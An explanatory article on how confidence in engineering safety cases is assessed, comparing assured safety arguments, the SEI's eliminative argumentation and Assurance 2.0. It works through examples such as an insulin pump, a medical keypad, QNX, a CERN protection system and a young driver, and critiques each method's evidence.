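# Confidence in safety cases: assured safety arguments, eliminative argumentation and Assurance 2.0

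## What is confidence in a safety case, and why give it an argument of its own?

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given environment. Engineers call a similar argument about another property, such as security, an assurance case. Railways, car makers, nuclear operators, aviation, medical device firms, the oil and gas industry and armed forces use safety cases. The practice grew out of the Windscale reactor fire of 1957, the Flixborough factory explosion of 1974 and the Piper Alpha oil platform fire of 1988 (Hawkins, 2025, *Developing Compelling Safety Cases*).

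Confidence in a safety case is how strongly one is justified in believing its claims. Anyone who relies on a safety case has to judge this, because a safety case can be worthless. In 2006 the Royal Air Force lost a Nimrod aircraft over Afghanistan. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, called the aircraft's safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish" and thought a careful one would have prevented the loss. Three methods for assessing confidence are assured safety arguments (2011), eliminative argumentation (developed by the Software Engineering Institute from 2012 to 2015) and Assurance 2.0 (2020).

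All three start from an argument whose parts are set out explicitly. The most common way to draw one is the Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), a diagram language that began at the University of York in the early 1990s. In GSN, a claim is called a goal and drawn as a rectangle. The top goal might read "System is acceptably safe to operate". Below it, a parallelogram called a strategy explains how the claim will be supported, perhaps by addressing each hazard in turn. Each hazard then gets its own goal, such as "Hazard 1 mitigated". A context element beside the strategy refers to the list of hazards. The branching stops at goals that can be supported directly by evidence, such as a fault-tree analysis or a test report. A circle, called a solution, marks that evidence. Arrows with solid heads mean "supported by", and those with hollow heads mean "in the context of".

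Drawing an argument does not make it true, as the *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard Version 2* (2018) points out. The standard is the work of the Assurance Case Working Group of the Safety-Critical Systems Club (SCSC), a British professional network that maintains the notation. Each arrow in a diagram shows only that the author thinks the lower elements are enough to support the upper one. Most of these steps are inductive, meaning that true premises make the conclusion probable but don't prove it. The standard gives the example of inferring that a driver is breaking the speed limit because the vehicle is doing 80 miles an hour. If the road turns out to be private, the premise is still true but the conclusion no longer follows.

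Evidence has the same weakness. Software tests that all pass may still mislead because the test cases missed a requirement, the test team ran a different version of the program, the mechanism that decides what counts as a pass was faulty, or someone corrupted the results before the analysis.

### Risk in the system, doubt about the case

In *The Interpretation and Evaluation of Assurance Cases* (2015), John Rushby, a computer scientist at SRI International, distinguishes this kind of doubt from the risk that the system poses, which is easy to confuse with it. He writes that a decision to deploy usually depends on an estimate of risk, such as the probability of a dangerous failure. Confidence can also be expressed as a probability, but that probability is a person's degree of belief in the case.

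A short formula connects them:

R = P_ok × R_ok + (1 − P_ok) × R_notok

Here R is the overall risk, P_ok is the probability that the argument is right, R_ok is the risk if it is right, and R_notok is the risk if it is wrong. In an invented example, a safety case concludes that the chance of a fatal failure is one in a million per year, so R_ok is 10^-6. Its readers are 99% sure of the argument, so P_ok is 0.99. If the argument is wrong, the chance is one in a thousand per year, so R_notok is 10^-3. The first term is about 10^-6 and the second is 10^-5. The total is about 1.1 × 10^-5, eleven times the risk stated in the case, and about nine tenths of it comes from the chance that the argument is wrong.

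If the engineers make the system ten times safer on the argument's own terms, R_ok falls to 10^-7, but the total barely moves, to 1.01 × 10^-5. If they instead cut the chance of a wrong argument from one in a hundred to one in a thousand, the total drops to about 2 × 10^-6. With numbers like these, effort spent on the argument lowers the total far more than further effort on the design. That depends on R_notok being large, which it may not be, because a system can be perfectly safe even if the argument for it is wrong. But nobody has analysed R_notok, because it applies only when the analysis has failed.

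### The 2011 method

*A New Approach to Creating Clear Safety Arguments* (Hawkins, Kelly and colleagues, 2011) proposed giving this second kind of doubt its own argument. Their "assured safety argument" consists of a safety argument about the system and a confidence argument, which gives reasons to believe the safety argument.

They complained that safety case authors were writing both arguments at once. Authors usually decided what to include by asking, "Does this have any possible bearing on the safety of the system?" Nearly everything does, so a claim that an alarm limits a hazard ends up beside a claim that the testers were well trained, although the first is about the system's safety and the second is about how far to trust the test evidence. Authors also add material "just in case", and the argument becomes so long that reviewers lose track of how each claim relates to a hazard and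 struggle to notice missing steps. They note that the Nimrod review had found many of the same faults.

The remedy starts by strictly limiting the safety argument to what has a direct role in the causal chain to a hazard, so every claim in it must be about the system, its parts or their properties. A test report may appear as evidence or context, but a claim about how well somebody ran the tests belongs in the confidence argument. General reassurance is not allowed there either, because each part of the confidence argument must attach to a particular assertion in the safety argument. Hawkins and colleagues call the point of attachment an assurance claim point and draw it as a small black square on a link in the diagram. They distinguish three kinds of assurance claim point.

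| Assertion | What the author is asserting | Where the claim point sits |
|---|---|---|
| Inference | The sub-claims, if true, are enough for the parent claim (if every hazard is mitigated, the system is acceptably safe) | On the link between the parent claim and its strategy or sub-claims |
| Context | The background information is right for this system and use, and free of flaws (this is the relevant hazard list) | On the link to the context element |
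| Solution | The evidence is trustworthy and suits the claim (these stress tests show that the component tolerates the defined forces) | On the link to the evidence |

At each claim point the author has to persuade a sceptical reader of three things:

1. There are grounds for believing the assertion.
2. The author has identified the uncertainties that remain.
3. Those uncertainties are too slight to cause concern.

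An assurance deficit is a gap in knowledge that prevents total confidence. Suppose a safety case claims that a program will always return a value, but nobody has analysed the program's control flow to rule out infinite loops. The missing analysis is a deficit. Doing it might confirm the claim, or refute it by finding an infinite loop. A list of deficits therefore helps narrow the search for counter-evidence, which would otherwise have no bounds.

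An author can reduce a deficit in four ways:

- change the design, for example by adding a hardware backup where the software is too hard to vouch for;
- change how people operate the system, for example by restricting the conditions of use;
- change the safety argument, for example by adding an independent source of evidence;
- add evidence to the confidence argument, for example by extending the coverage of the software tests.

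No project can close every gap, however much evidence it collects, so Hawkins and colleagues ask that the effort spent on a deficit reflect its risk. Experts judge that risk by how likely the affected assertion is to be false and how much damage that would do to the safety argument. The template Hawkins and colleagues give for a confidence argument requires at least one of two grounds for accepting any deficit that remains. Either significant counter-evidence is unlikely to exist, or the safety argument is insensitive to the deficit because other arguments and evidence would hold up without the doubtful part.

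All of this reasoning is in words. Hawkins and colleagues accept that confidence can be quantified but leave that to those who find it useful. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, instead express confidence in a claim as a subjective probability.

### A worked example: the insulin pump

A hypothetical insulin pump illustrates the method. The top claim is that the pump is adequately safe for routine use, and the strategy is to argue over five hazards: low blood sugar, high blood sugar, electric shock, infection, and allergic reaction to the pump's materials. Four context elements supply the pump design documentation, the hazard list, the details of patients and surroundings, and the definitions of "adequately safe" and "routine use". The argument therefore has five claim points, one for the strategy and one for each context element.

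The claim point on the strategy needs little support, because arguing safety hazard by hazard is standard practice in safety engineering. Other claim points are harder than they look. One level down, the argument about excess insulin separates infusions the patient commanded from those the patient did not. Some pumps communicate over Bluetooth, so the definition of a commanded infusion has to specify whether it includes a dose triggered by an attacker.

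In the pump example, one claim point concerns the design documentation. If the documents do not match the pump, an argument that relies on them may not hold. The confidence argument has two parts, one about whether the documentation is trustworthy and one about whether it is appropriate to use here.

Under trustworthiness they name two deficits. Somebody might have supplied the wrong version of the document, or the commercial word processor used to write it might have corrupted the text. They develop only the second, and use both grounds for accepting it. Counter-evidence is unlikely, since there are no field reports of such faults in the program. The safety argument is also insensitive to the deficit, because engineers test and analyse the pump as built, and would find an error in the document when the pump behaved differently.

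The concern about appropriateness is that a patient may have tampered with the pump since it left the factory, so the document may no longer describe it accurately. The argument against this again uses both grounds. Patients of this kind are generally responsible, and there are no reports of tampering. The pump also runs consistency checks on itself, which would very probably detect an alteration and raise an alarm.

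Laying the reasons out like this makes them easy to attack, and all three here have weaknesses. "No reports" is weak evidence if problems go unreported, and a patient who has modified a pump has little reason to mention it. The appeal to testing works only if the testers get their expected results from somewhere other than the suspect document; otherwise the expected and actual results can contain the same error. The tampering argument is nearly circular, because it relies on checks built into the pump when the deficit is that the pump may no longer be as it was built. A reviewer could raise all three points within minutes of seeing the diagram, but would have had a much harder time finding them in a long mixed argument. Exposing weak reasons is a real advantage, though the author still has to find better ones.

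### Where the method strains

Coverage is the most obvious difficulty. A complete confidence argument would address every inference, every piece of context and every item of evidence. The two levels shown of the pump argument already have ten claim points, although four of the five hazards are undeveloped and no evidence is cited. Hawkins and colleagues concede that full coverage may be impractical for a large system, and suggest giving priority to the assertions behind the most significant arguments for risk reduction. The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group's *Assurance Case Guidance* (2021) goes further. It drops the expectation of completeness and advises authors to pick out the assertions that are critical, unusual or hard to justify. This is sensible, but it lets authors decide which assertions to examine, and they may overlook a false one because everyone considers it obvious.

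Two lines of argument may look independent but share a deficit, such as a flawed model of the system, that undermines both. A review that takes the claim points one at a time will miss this. The paper assigns the problem to the overall confidence argument, where someone should check for common weaknesses and justify any claim that strength in one place makes up for a shortfall in another. It gives no procedure for either task.

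A confidence argument consists of claims, inferences and evidence, just as a safety argument does, so a sceptic can ask for confidence in that too, which starts a regress. Hawkins and colleagues would keep breaking down the supporting claims until "no reasonable observer would deny" that the evidence counts in their favour. This gives the author a place to stop, but evidence can count in favour of a claim without being enough to establish it. It is harder to show that the deficits have been identified. Hawkins and colleagues ask for this identification to be as complete as practicable, but the pump example leaves that branch undeveloped and shows only how to accept deficits that have already been identified.

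The authors report "preliminary experience" of clearer arguments and a smaller core safety argument, but they give no figures and no comparison with conventional safety cases. The core is bound to shrink somewhat because the method moves material out of it. The authors do not report whether reviewers catch more faults, which is the result that would matter.

### What became of it

Assurance claim points took ten years to enter the GSN standard. Version 2 has none. The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard Version 3* (2021) adds them and reuses the insulin pump example to explain them. It also usefully allows a claim point to sit on an element as well as on a link. The single point for the pump documentation therefore becomes two, one on the document for its trustworthiness and one on the link for its appropriateness. Adoption shows that practitioners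 wanted the notation, but it is not independent evidence of benefit, since Hawkins and Kelly both contributed to the standard.

Rushby agrees that confidence claims do not belong in the main structure of claims, but he would keep only the claim points on evidence and drop those on inferences and context. In his view, an inference can already be defended in the justification that GSN lets authors attach to a strategy, and a reason why a step is valid is a different kind of thing from a claim. On context, he follows a proposal by Patrick Graydon, who developed the 2011 method with three others, that context elements should only explain what terms mean. A definition cannot be right or wrong, so it does not need a confidence claim.

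The objection to claim points on context only moves the doubt to another part of the case. If the hazard list merely defines "credible hazards", somebody still has to argue elsewhere in the case that the pump has no others. Rushby's stricter reading would at least make that claim explicit.

Hawkins has since revised the method. He keeps the separate arguments (the safety argument is now the "risk argument") and the claim points, but changes how an author decides where to put them. After each new level of the risk argument, the developers look for challenges to it, meaning reasons why some part might be false or might not follow. They then rebut the challenge, change the system or the argument, write a confidence argument, write an operational argument about how people will use and maintain the system, or set up monitoring to catch counter-evidence later. A confidence argument is thus one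 possible answer to a specific doubt. Independent reviewers also look for challenges, and the case stays under review for as long as the system is in use. Hawkins wants to counter confirmation bias, the habit of collecting support for a conclusion already reached, and to stop teams from writing the safety case after the design is finished.

This version uses the pump example again. Tampering is still a worry, but this time the developers answer it with pre-release tests showing that the pump is tamper-proof, which is much better evidence than an absence of complaints. The hazard log at first leaves out allergic reactions. Experience with earlier pumps provides the counter-evidence, and the developers add the hazard to the log and a matching claim to the argument. For the design documentation, the confidence argument now covers the engineers' qualifications, the reviews and the document management.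 It no longer lists residual deficits or gives grounds for accepting each one, which makes it shorter but prevents a reader from seeing which doubts the author knew about and accepted.

The method is more developed than the evidence for it. Hawkins uses the pump as a simple illustration and leaves trials on more complex systems and assessment by independent safety case developers to future work.

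## Can confidence be built by eliminating doubts, and can the doubts be counted?

In the 2011 method, an author gives reasons to believe an assertion and then identifies the gaps in those reasons. Eliminative argumentation starts with the doubts. John Goodenough, Charles Weinstock and Ari Klein developed it at the Software Engineering Institute (SEI), a US federally funded research centre at Carnegie Mellon University. In their view, confidence in a claim grows only as people find reasons to doubt it and show that those reasons do not hold.

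The idea goes back to Francis Bacon, who in 1620 rejected generalising from a list of favourable cases. Graydon (2016), in *Defining Baconian Probability for Use in Assurance Argumentation*, recounts how the philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen developed it into a theory called eliminative induction. Cohen's example was Karl von Frisch's work on whether bees can tell colours apart. Von Frisch put a transparent source of sugar on blue cardboard, and bees returned to it. They might have been following the cardboard's shape or smell, so he varied those too. Repeating the first trial a hundred times could have exposed a mistake in it but could not have ruled out smell. David Schum later applied the idea to chains of reasoning about single events, such as a court's doubts about a witness's honesty, objectivity or eyesight.

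Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein argue in *Eliminative Induction* (2013) that a passed test counts only if engineers know which doubt it removes. Their *Toward a Theory of Assurance Case Confidence* (2012) gives the example of a program made of four blocks of code. The claim is that no block contains an error so serious that the block fails every time it runs. One successful test runs three of the blocks. If one block in a thousand has such an error, the test raises the probability that the program has none only from 0.996 to 0.999. The same test removes three of the four doubts, one for each block it runs.

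The SEI writes this count as 3|4 and calls it a Baconian probability. In general, i|n means that i of n identified reasons for doubt have been eliminated. It is not a fraction, since 2|4 leaves two doubts open and 1|2 leaves one. A score of 0|n means that no doubts have been eliminated yet, not that the claim is false. The count shows what the test achieved, which the ordinary probability does not show, but it leaves out the useful fact that such errors are rare.

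### Three kinds of defeater

Goodenough and colleagues call a reason for doubt a defeater, a term from the philosophy of reasoning. They recognise three kinds and illustrate them with the argument "Tweety can fly because Tweety is a bird".

- A rebutting defeater attacks the claim. Tweety is a penguin, so Tweety cannot fly.
- An undermining defeater attacks the evidence. Tweety is a bat, so the premise that Tweety is a bird is false.
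- An undercutting defeater attacks the inference. Tweety belongs to a species that flies but is still a juvenile, so being a bird does not settle the matter.

Bats can fly, so in the second case the conclusion is true even though the argument for it fails. A defeater only has to show that the argument gives no good reason to believe a claim, which may still be true. A reviewer can use the three kinds of defeater as a guide, looking for counterexamples to each claim, faults in each piece of evidence, and conditions under which each inference would fail.

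### A worked example: the keypad

A confidence map is a diagram of claims, evidence, inference rules and defeaters. Goodenough and colleagues draw one for a medical device whose users enter settings on a keypad. The top claim is that the design has dealt with entry errors caused by the keypad. Three defeaters would rebut it: users may press two keys at once, they may read the markings differently, or one press may register twice. Eliminating all three supports the claim only if the keypad has no other relevant design errors. The map therefore includes that inference rule and attaches an undercutting defeater to it, that the list of errors may be incomplete. A GSN diagram of the same argument leaves both the rule and the doubt implicit.

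The authors then develop the claim that answers the second doubt, "Keypad markings are unambiguous".

1. They ask what would rebut it. Experts might find ambiguous markings in the design, or users might make errors because of them.
2. They bring evidence against each possibility. A design review found no ambiguities, and the logs show no user errors.
3. They ask how the evidence could be invalid. The experts may have reviewed an old design, and the logs may be inaccurate.
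4. They write out the two inference rules, from a clean review to unambiguous markings and from clean logs to unambiguous markings, and ask when each would fail.

The map now contains eight defeaters. The count excludes the two from the first step because more specific ones have replaced them, leaving six at the ends of the branches.

| Remaining defeater | Kind | Eliminated? |
|---|---|---|
| The reviewed design is not the current one | Undermining | Yes |
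| The review process was deficient | Undercutting | Yes |
| The logs are inaccurate | Undermining | Yes |
| There were too few trials to meet every situation that exposes an ambiguity | Undercutting | Yes |
| The users were atypical | Undercutting | No |
| The conditions of use were atypical | Undercutting | No |

Confidence in the claim is therefore 4|6. The two open defeaters are the residual doubt, and the next step in addressing them would be to run trials with typical users in typical conditions.

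The map gives a reason for only one of the four eliminations, which is that the review followed accepted practice for such reviews. It marks the other three as needing no further argument. One of those three is hard to accept while the last row stays open. If the conditions were atypical, the trials may well have missed a situation that exposes an ambiguity, however many trials there were.

In principle, one can keep raising doubts for ever. Goodenough and colleagues stop when a point is so obvious that no further doubt would be credible, much as the 2011 method stops where no reasonable observer would object. Their 2015 report, *Eliminative Argumentation*, distinguishes two reasons for stopping. Graydon explains that authors mark an inference rule "OK" if it is true by definition, and "assumed OK" where "positing a new doubt seems unproductive". Marking a rule "assumed OK" is a judgement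 that a reviewer can dispute.

Sometimes a doubt turns out to be right. If tests show that a system fails in the cold, its makers can fix it or narrow the claim by telling users not to operate it below freezing. *Confidence About Evidence and Its Role in an Argument* (Goodenough, 2015) adds two responses: showing that the reported failure was not really a failure, or accepting lower confidence in the claim.

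### 4,603 tests without a failure

The 2015 report also applies the method to statistical testing. The claim is that a system is acceptably reliable, meaning that its probability of failure on demand is below 0.001, with 99% statistical certainty. The defeater is that at least one failure occurs in 4,603 tests chosen at random to match operational use.

That number comes from a short calculation. If the true failure probability were 0.001, the chance of passing one test would be 0.999, and the chance of passing 4,603 independent tests would be 0.999^4603, or about 0.01. A worse system would be even less likely to pass them all. Passing every test therefore rules out failure probabilities of 0.001 or more at the 99% confidence level. The chance that the system meets the target also depends on what was known about it before testing, so it is not necessarily 99%.

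The calculation assumes the tests were independent and resembled real use. It cannot reveal a faulty method of deciding what counts as a pass, or a difference between the tested version and the one that goes into service. Each of these is a separate defeater, and more tests of the same kind would not remove any of them.

The map has a second line of argument based on static analysis, in which software tools examine the code without running it. Goodenough lists ways a clean result could mislead. The tools may be unable to detect some errors, engineers may have misused them or left out some of the code, and a human reviewer may have dismissed a real error as a false alarm. Even a perfect analysis would miss timing, design, specification and requirements errors. Random testing can catch some of these, so the two lines of argument complement each other. Both could still miss a mistake in the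 requirements if the testers used the same requirements to decide what counts as a pass.

The example also shows how poorly a count can reflect the strength of evidence. The map splits the tests between two defeaters, one for a sequence of 4,100 and one for 503 more. After 4,100 clean tests, the score for this pair is 1|2, although the statistical certainty is already about 98%. Once all the tests have passed, doubling their number would support a failure probability about half as large, but the count would stay the same unless somebody tightened the claim. The SEI researchers accept this, since in their framework an eliminated doubt needs no more evidence.

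### What the count leaves out

Graydon, who had helped develop the 2011 method and was by then at NASA, argues that the SEI authors changed the meaning of i|n. Cohen's number was a rank. Each field of enquiry had its own list of tests, starting with those most likely to refute a hypothesis. Each test repeated the variations in all the earlier ones and added another, so a hypothesis that passed the third test had also passed the first two. For two hypotheses tested against the same list, 3|n always meant better support than 2|n, though not by any particular amount.

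Cohen considered counting the trials a hypothesis had passed, but rejected the idea because some tests reveal much more than others. In a study of bird plumage, for example, whether the birds are mating probably matters more than the temperature. He also saw no basis to compare intermediate scores between fields. Schum did add up unanswered questions along a chain of reasoning, but he too insisted that the scores were ranks, which cannot be combined by arithmetic.

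The SEI version has no agreed list, order or nesting of tests. In Graydon's example, test results support a claim that software meets a safety requirement. One defeater is that the team tested the wrong version. Another is that a random bit flip in a computer's memory corrupted the test report as somebody typed it. Eliminating either gives 1|2, but the case has a serious problem only if the first remains open.

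The score also depends on how an analyst divides up the same doubt. The single test of the four-block program runs three of the blocks and leaves one untested, so it scores 3|4 when the analyst counts blocks. An analyst who counts paths gets 1|2 for the same test, because the program has only two paths and the test follows one of them.

The SEI researchers knew about this, since the example is their own. They advise readers to look at the remaining doubts instead of comparing such scores, and in both cases one doubt remains. They also argue that a sensible developer would leave out trivial defeaters, just as developers leave absurdly unlikely hazards out of a safety case.

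The second reply deals with the bit flip but not the general problem, because serious defeaters also differ in weight. Graydon adds that two honest analysts can divide the same doubts differently, even if neither pads the list. The first reply is good advice if it means reading the list of open doubts, but counting them has the same problem. The two open doubts about the keypad could just as well be written as one, that the trials did not represent real use, which would reduce the residual count from two to one with no new evidence.

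Changing the counting rule can matter even more. The 2012 report gives the four-block argument a total of 4|8, after adding doubts about the test and about the inference. The 2013 rule, which counts only the most specific defeaters, would give the same argument 1|5. Three of the four eliminations in the 2012 count rest on the single test, and all three doubts about that test are still open. If the test result is wrong, those three eliminations fail together.

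If a team eliminates one more defeater from a fixed list, its higher score does reflect greater support for the claim. But the list is not fixed in practice, and a team that searches harder will find more doubts and may score worse. A careless team that thinks of only one doubt and eliminates it scores 1|1, which is total confidence on the SEI definition.

Graydon asks for a different name for the count, to avoid confusion with Cohen's ranks, and for evidence that the number helps people more than it misleads them. In 2016 he knew of no published study that showed this, but he does not conclude that counting is useless. His objections do not apply to the confidence map, because a reader can judge the listed doubts without a score.

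### Eliminative argumentation in use

Two of the three SEI authors have since used a verbal scale. In *Incremental Assurance Through Eliminative Argumentation*, Diemert, Goodenough and colleagues (2023) rate confidence that a doubt is resolved as unknown, low, moderate or high. They consider zero residual doubt impractical for real systems, so they use each inference rule to specify how much confidence a given combination of evidence provides.

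The example draws on a safety case that Raytheon Canada prepared for an air traffic system it supplied to Nav Canada, the country's air navigation provider. Controllers give each aircraft a code that the software uses to identify it. If two aircraft have the same code, the screen might show one aircraft's altitude for the other. The claim is that codes are unique except for tolerably short periods. One defeater is that an aircraft may arrive from another airspace with a code already in use. The answer is that the system will detect and resolve the clash in time.

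Software tests, simulations and historical data support the part of the argument about detection, but the simulations may not have covered enough operating conditions. Their scripts come from real operations, which gives low confidence that the coverage is sufficient. An analysis showing that the simulations cover the known hazardous scenarios would raise this confidence to high, but it is not yet available. The low rating therefore prevents high confidence that the system will detect duplicates in time. The team can see which evidence to collect next. The ratings are still engineering judgements, and the authors leave a formal way of combining them to further research.

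BlackBerry QNX, which makes an operating system for safety-critical products, prepared six assurance cases for it between 2010 and 2016, and all of them satisfied the auditors. For the 2018 certification, the company added eliminative argumentation to GSN. Hobbs (2019) reports in *Experience with Assurance Case Preparation* that this uncovered more than twenty problems the earlier cases had missed. Some needed changes that would take time, and the company sent its certifier, TÜV Rheinland, thirteen requests for temporary concessions.

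One problem concerned a rule that programmers must publish static analysis results with every code change submitted for review. When asked whether people followed the rule, programmers had always said yes, and a spot check supported this. When asked whether they could recall anyone breaking it, some said that revised versions of a change sometimes went back to reviewers without new results. They had worried about this for some time but had never had a good opportunity to mention it. Other doubts led to the discovery that a bulletin telling customers about safety-related bugs sometimes went out late, and that deliberately injected faults did not accurately represent random errors in the field.

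The account is persuasive because these were real faults in an established product, but it is a company's report on its own work, with no comparison group. Hobbs notes that ordinary audits could have found all the published examples, although they had not. The change of question may be the main reason the faults were found, and a team could ask the same question without drawing a confidence map. Baconian probabilities played no part, since QNX did not use the method quantitatively.

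CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, provided a more open test. Engineers from Critical Systems Labs, a Canadian safety consultancy, worked with university researchers on an argument about the system that protects the Large Hadron Collider from its own particle beams. *Assurance Case Arguments in the Large* (Millet, Diemert and colleagues, 2023) describes the resulting argument, which has 509 elements, including 105 defeaters. CERN's experts confirmed that ten of the defeaters exposed risks that nothing in the system mitigated.

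Viger, Joyce and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Usefulness of Assurance Cases*, used the same project to measure the method's effort and benefits. The argument took about 92 working days, a small effort compared with the roughly $200 million they estimate CERN spent on the protection system. The team found defeaters that the source documents did not mention. CERN's experts accepted all the defeaters the team found and added only a handful. Viger and colleagues conclude from this that the method finds valid doubts and misses few.

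That conclusion is stronger than the study supports. The team worked from public documents, so CERN staff may already have known about doubts that those documents omit. Experts reviewing a finished list may also think of fewer omissions than they would starting from scratch. The evaluators were not independent either. Critical Systems Labs makes the software used to build the argument, and the three CERN experts whom Millet and colleagues thank for reviewing it are co-authors of the later paper.

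Practitioners' other reports are favourable but informal. Simon Diemert and Jeff Joyce of Critical Systems Labs described their experience with eliminative argumentation in a paper at the IEEE Systems Conference in 2020. Millet and colleagues cite the paper for the value of residual doubts in explaining risk to managers, regulators and customers, and Viger and colleagues cite it as showing that the method is easy to learn. Diemert (2026) writes in *Confidence in Dynamic Assurance Cases* that little is known about how far practitioners have adopted any method of assessing confidence.

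None of these projects gave the same system to a second team using a conventional safety case. A fair experiment would also need a third team that used a conventional case but was told to look for faults, to separate the effect of the notation from the effect of that instruction. If the experimenters planted known flaws in the system, they could count how many each team found.

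## How does Assurance 2.0 decide whether a safety case is sound?

Robin Bloomfield, of City St George's, University of London, and John Rushby want a safety case to give an "indefeasible" justification for its top claim. In *Assurance 2.0* (2020), they borrow the term from the philosophy of knowledge. A justification is indefeasible when people have dealt with every doubt they know of and no credible doubt remains that would change the conclusion. Some known doubts may stay in the case if someone has examined and accepted each one.

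Developers and reviewers alternate between challenging the argument with defeaters and judging its logic. They consider probabilities only after the argument has passed. For a less critical system, they may then accept weaker evidence to save money, but they must not leave a gap in the logic.

### Six kinds of step

Assurance 2.0 limits authors to a few kinds of step, called blocks. It began with five, and Bloomfield and Rushby later added the exact defeater.

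| Block | What it does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence incorporation | Connects evidence to a claim about what somebody measured | Test records support "the tests reached the specified coverage of the code" |
| Concretion | Replaces a vague claim with a precise one | "The system is reliable" becomes "the system fails less than once in 1,000 demands" |
| Substitution | Moves from a claim about one property to a claim about another | From "the tests reached the specified coverage" to "the program has no unreachable code" |
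| Decomposition | Splits a claim over parts, hazards or periods of time | One claim for each hazard |
| Calculation | Works out one value from others | A system's failure rate from the rates of its parts |
| Exact defeater | Brings in the negation of a claim | Refuting "the system is unsafe" to establish "the system is safe" |

Bloomfield and Rushby (2022), in *Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0*, discuss an example from a tutorial by Michael Holloway. A teenager asks his father whether his friend Tim may drive him to a game, and the father wants a case that Tim is a safe driver. Four subclaims support this claim: Tim has met the legal requirements, has had no accidents, has a reputation for driving safely, and has nothing going on in his life that might make him drive worse than usual. All four could be true of a bad driver, so the step from the subclaims to the claim is inductive.

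A sideclaim closes the gap by stating the conditions under which the step is sound. Here it would be that these four facts are enough to make a young man a safe driver. If the sideclaim and the subclaims are all true, the conclusion must be true as well, so the step is now deductive:

(sideclaim and subclaims) imply parent claim

Logically, the sideclaim is another premise, but Bloomfield and Rushby keep it separate because the conditions on a step are often the main source of doubt. To support this sideclaim, they would have specialists use accident statistics to write and review a theory of young men's driving, separately from the argument. The safety case would then cite the theory and show that it applies to Tim. This keeps the argument short and lets other cases use the same theory.

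The 2011 method would treat the same doubt as an assertion about an inference and address it in the separate confidence argument. Assurance 2.0 puts the doubt back into the main argument, which must resolve it to support the top claim.

A safety case can still be uncertain when its steps are deductive. If an argument addresses each hazard in turn, the sideclaim is that the developers have found all the hazards and considered them in combination. The usual evidence is that a competent team applied an accepted method diligently, but such a team can still miss a hazard. Making the step deductive moves this uncertainty into the sideclaim, where it is stated explicitly and has to be supported. Bloomfield and Rushby accept that some steps will remain inductive, and ask for arguments "as deductive as possible and inductive only as strictly necessary".

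In Assurance 2.0, an argument is valid if its claims fit together, so that each step delivers exactly the claim that the next one uses. Clarissa, a software tool that a Honeywell-led team built for the method, can check this. To be sound, an argument must also have a good justification for every step and strong enough evidence, and people have to judge whether it does.

### Weighing the evidence

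During the Second World War, the US Army Air Force asked statisticians where to add armour to its planes. Returning planes had 1.73 bullet holes per square foot in the fuselage and 1.11 in the engines. Analysts could examine only the planes that had survived, so the higher figure showed that a plane could get home with heavy damage to its fuselage. Abraham Wald inferred that planes hit in the engines were not getting home, and he recommended armouring the engines, even though the figures had seemed to favour the fuselage.

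In Assurance 2.0, an evidence incorporation block first supports a claim about "something measured", such as the test coverage achieved. A substitution block then usually leads to a claim about "something useful", such as the absence of unreachable code.

Assessors must then judge how strongly the evidence supports the useful claim. The probability of the claim given the evidence is a poor guide, because it may be high only because everyone believed the claim already. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend measures from confirmation theory, a branch of philosophy that studies how evidence supports hypotheses. One of them came out of wartime codebreaking by I. J. Good and Alan Turing:

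log [P(E|C) / P(E|not C)]

P(E|C) is the probability of seeing the evidence if the claim is true, and P(E|not C) is the probability of seeing it if the claim is false. If the two are equal, the logarithm is zero and the evidence has no weight, however probable the claim is. Suppose a team checked its test oracle, the mechanism that decides whether a test has passed, against the previous version of a system. The oracle would have done equally well in that check whether or not it can handle requirements that have changed since, so the check has no weight as evidence that it can.

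Bloomfield and Rushby illustrate the measure with a model of software testing in which the claim is that a program is correct and the evidence is that it passed its tests. They then change the model to require a testable specification, one from which engineers can derive tests that reveal whether it is right.

| | No such requirement | Testable specification required |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a correct program passes | 98.53% | 99.45% |
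| Chance that an incorrect program passes | 33.07% | 13.33% |
| Ratio of the two | about 3 | about 7.5 |
| Chance that a program that passed is correct | 99.49% | 99.85% |
| Chance that a program that failed is correct | 59.21% | 36.33% |

In the first column, a program that passes is almost certainly correct, but the tests add little to that confidence. The model's inputs imply a 98.5% chance that the program was correct before testing, or odds of about 66 to 1. Passing only triples those odds, to about 197 to 1 (99.49%), because a third of incorrect programs would also have passed. Much of this weakness comes from the oracle, which is unchecked in the model. A testable specification makes a good oracle more likely, so passing the tests is stronger evidence that the program is correct.

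The authors say they "plucked from the air" the numbers in this model, and the numbers do not quite fit together. In their table of inputs, an incorrect program has a 5% chance of passing with a correct oracle and a 30% chance with a bad one. The overall chance must lie between those two, so it cannot be the published 33.07%. The printed inputs give about 14%, and the ratios become about 7 and 13. The testable specification still strengthens the evidence, but the tests were already stronger than the published ratio suggests.

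Bloomfield and Rushby let assessors use words such as "low" and "high" instead of numbers, as long as the assessors think seriously about how the evidence would look if the claim were false. They suggest experimenting with numbers to find a threshold for acceptable evidence but give no general threshold, so two teams could give the same evidence the same weight and still disagree about whether it is enough.

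### What an open doubt does to the argument

*Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation In Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby, 2024) treats each claim in a case as true, false or unsupported. An open defeater makes the claim it challenges unsupported, regardless of any other support for that claim. A parent claim needs all its subclaims and its sideclaim to be true, so it becomes unsupported too, as does every claim above it, including the top claim.

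Suppose Jon's father attaches the defeater "Tim has no experience of driving after dark" to the claim that Tim is a safe driver. There are three ways to settle the defeater.

- **The doubt is refuted.** Tim turns out to have plenty of experience at night. The argument stands as if the father had never objected, and the objection stays on file as a comment for later readers.
- **The doubt is sustained.** Tim has never driven at night. This does not prove that he is unsafe, so the claim remains unsupported rather than false. Somebody has to change the argument or the plan, perhaps by having the father drive Jon home.
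- **The father accepts the doubt as residual.** The game should end well before sunset, and he judges the remaining risk small enough.

Defeaters can have defeaters of their own. Jon might answer with an exact defeater, "Tim does have experience of driving after dark", and support it with Tim's driving log. His father objects that Tim wrote the log himself. While that objection is open, Jon's answer is unsupported, the original doubt is open again, and the case for Tim fails. Under these rules, Jon has to establish the opposite of what his father said. If he only raises questions about the doubt, it becomes unsupported, and an unsupported defeater still blocks the claim. When a full refutation would be tedious, people can manually mark a defeater as addressed, with a written explanation.

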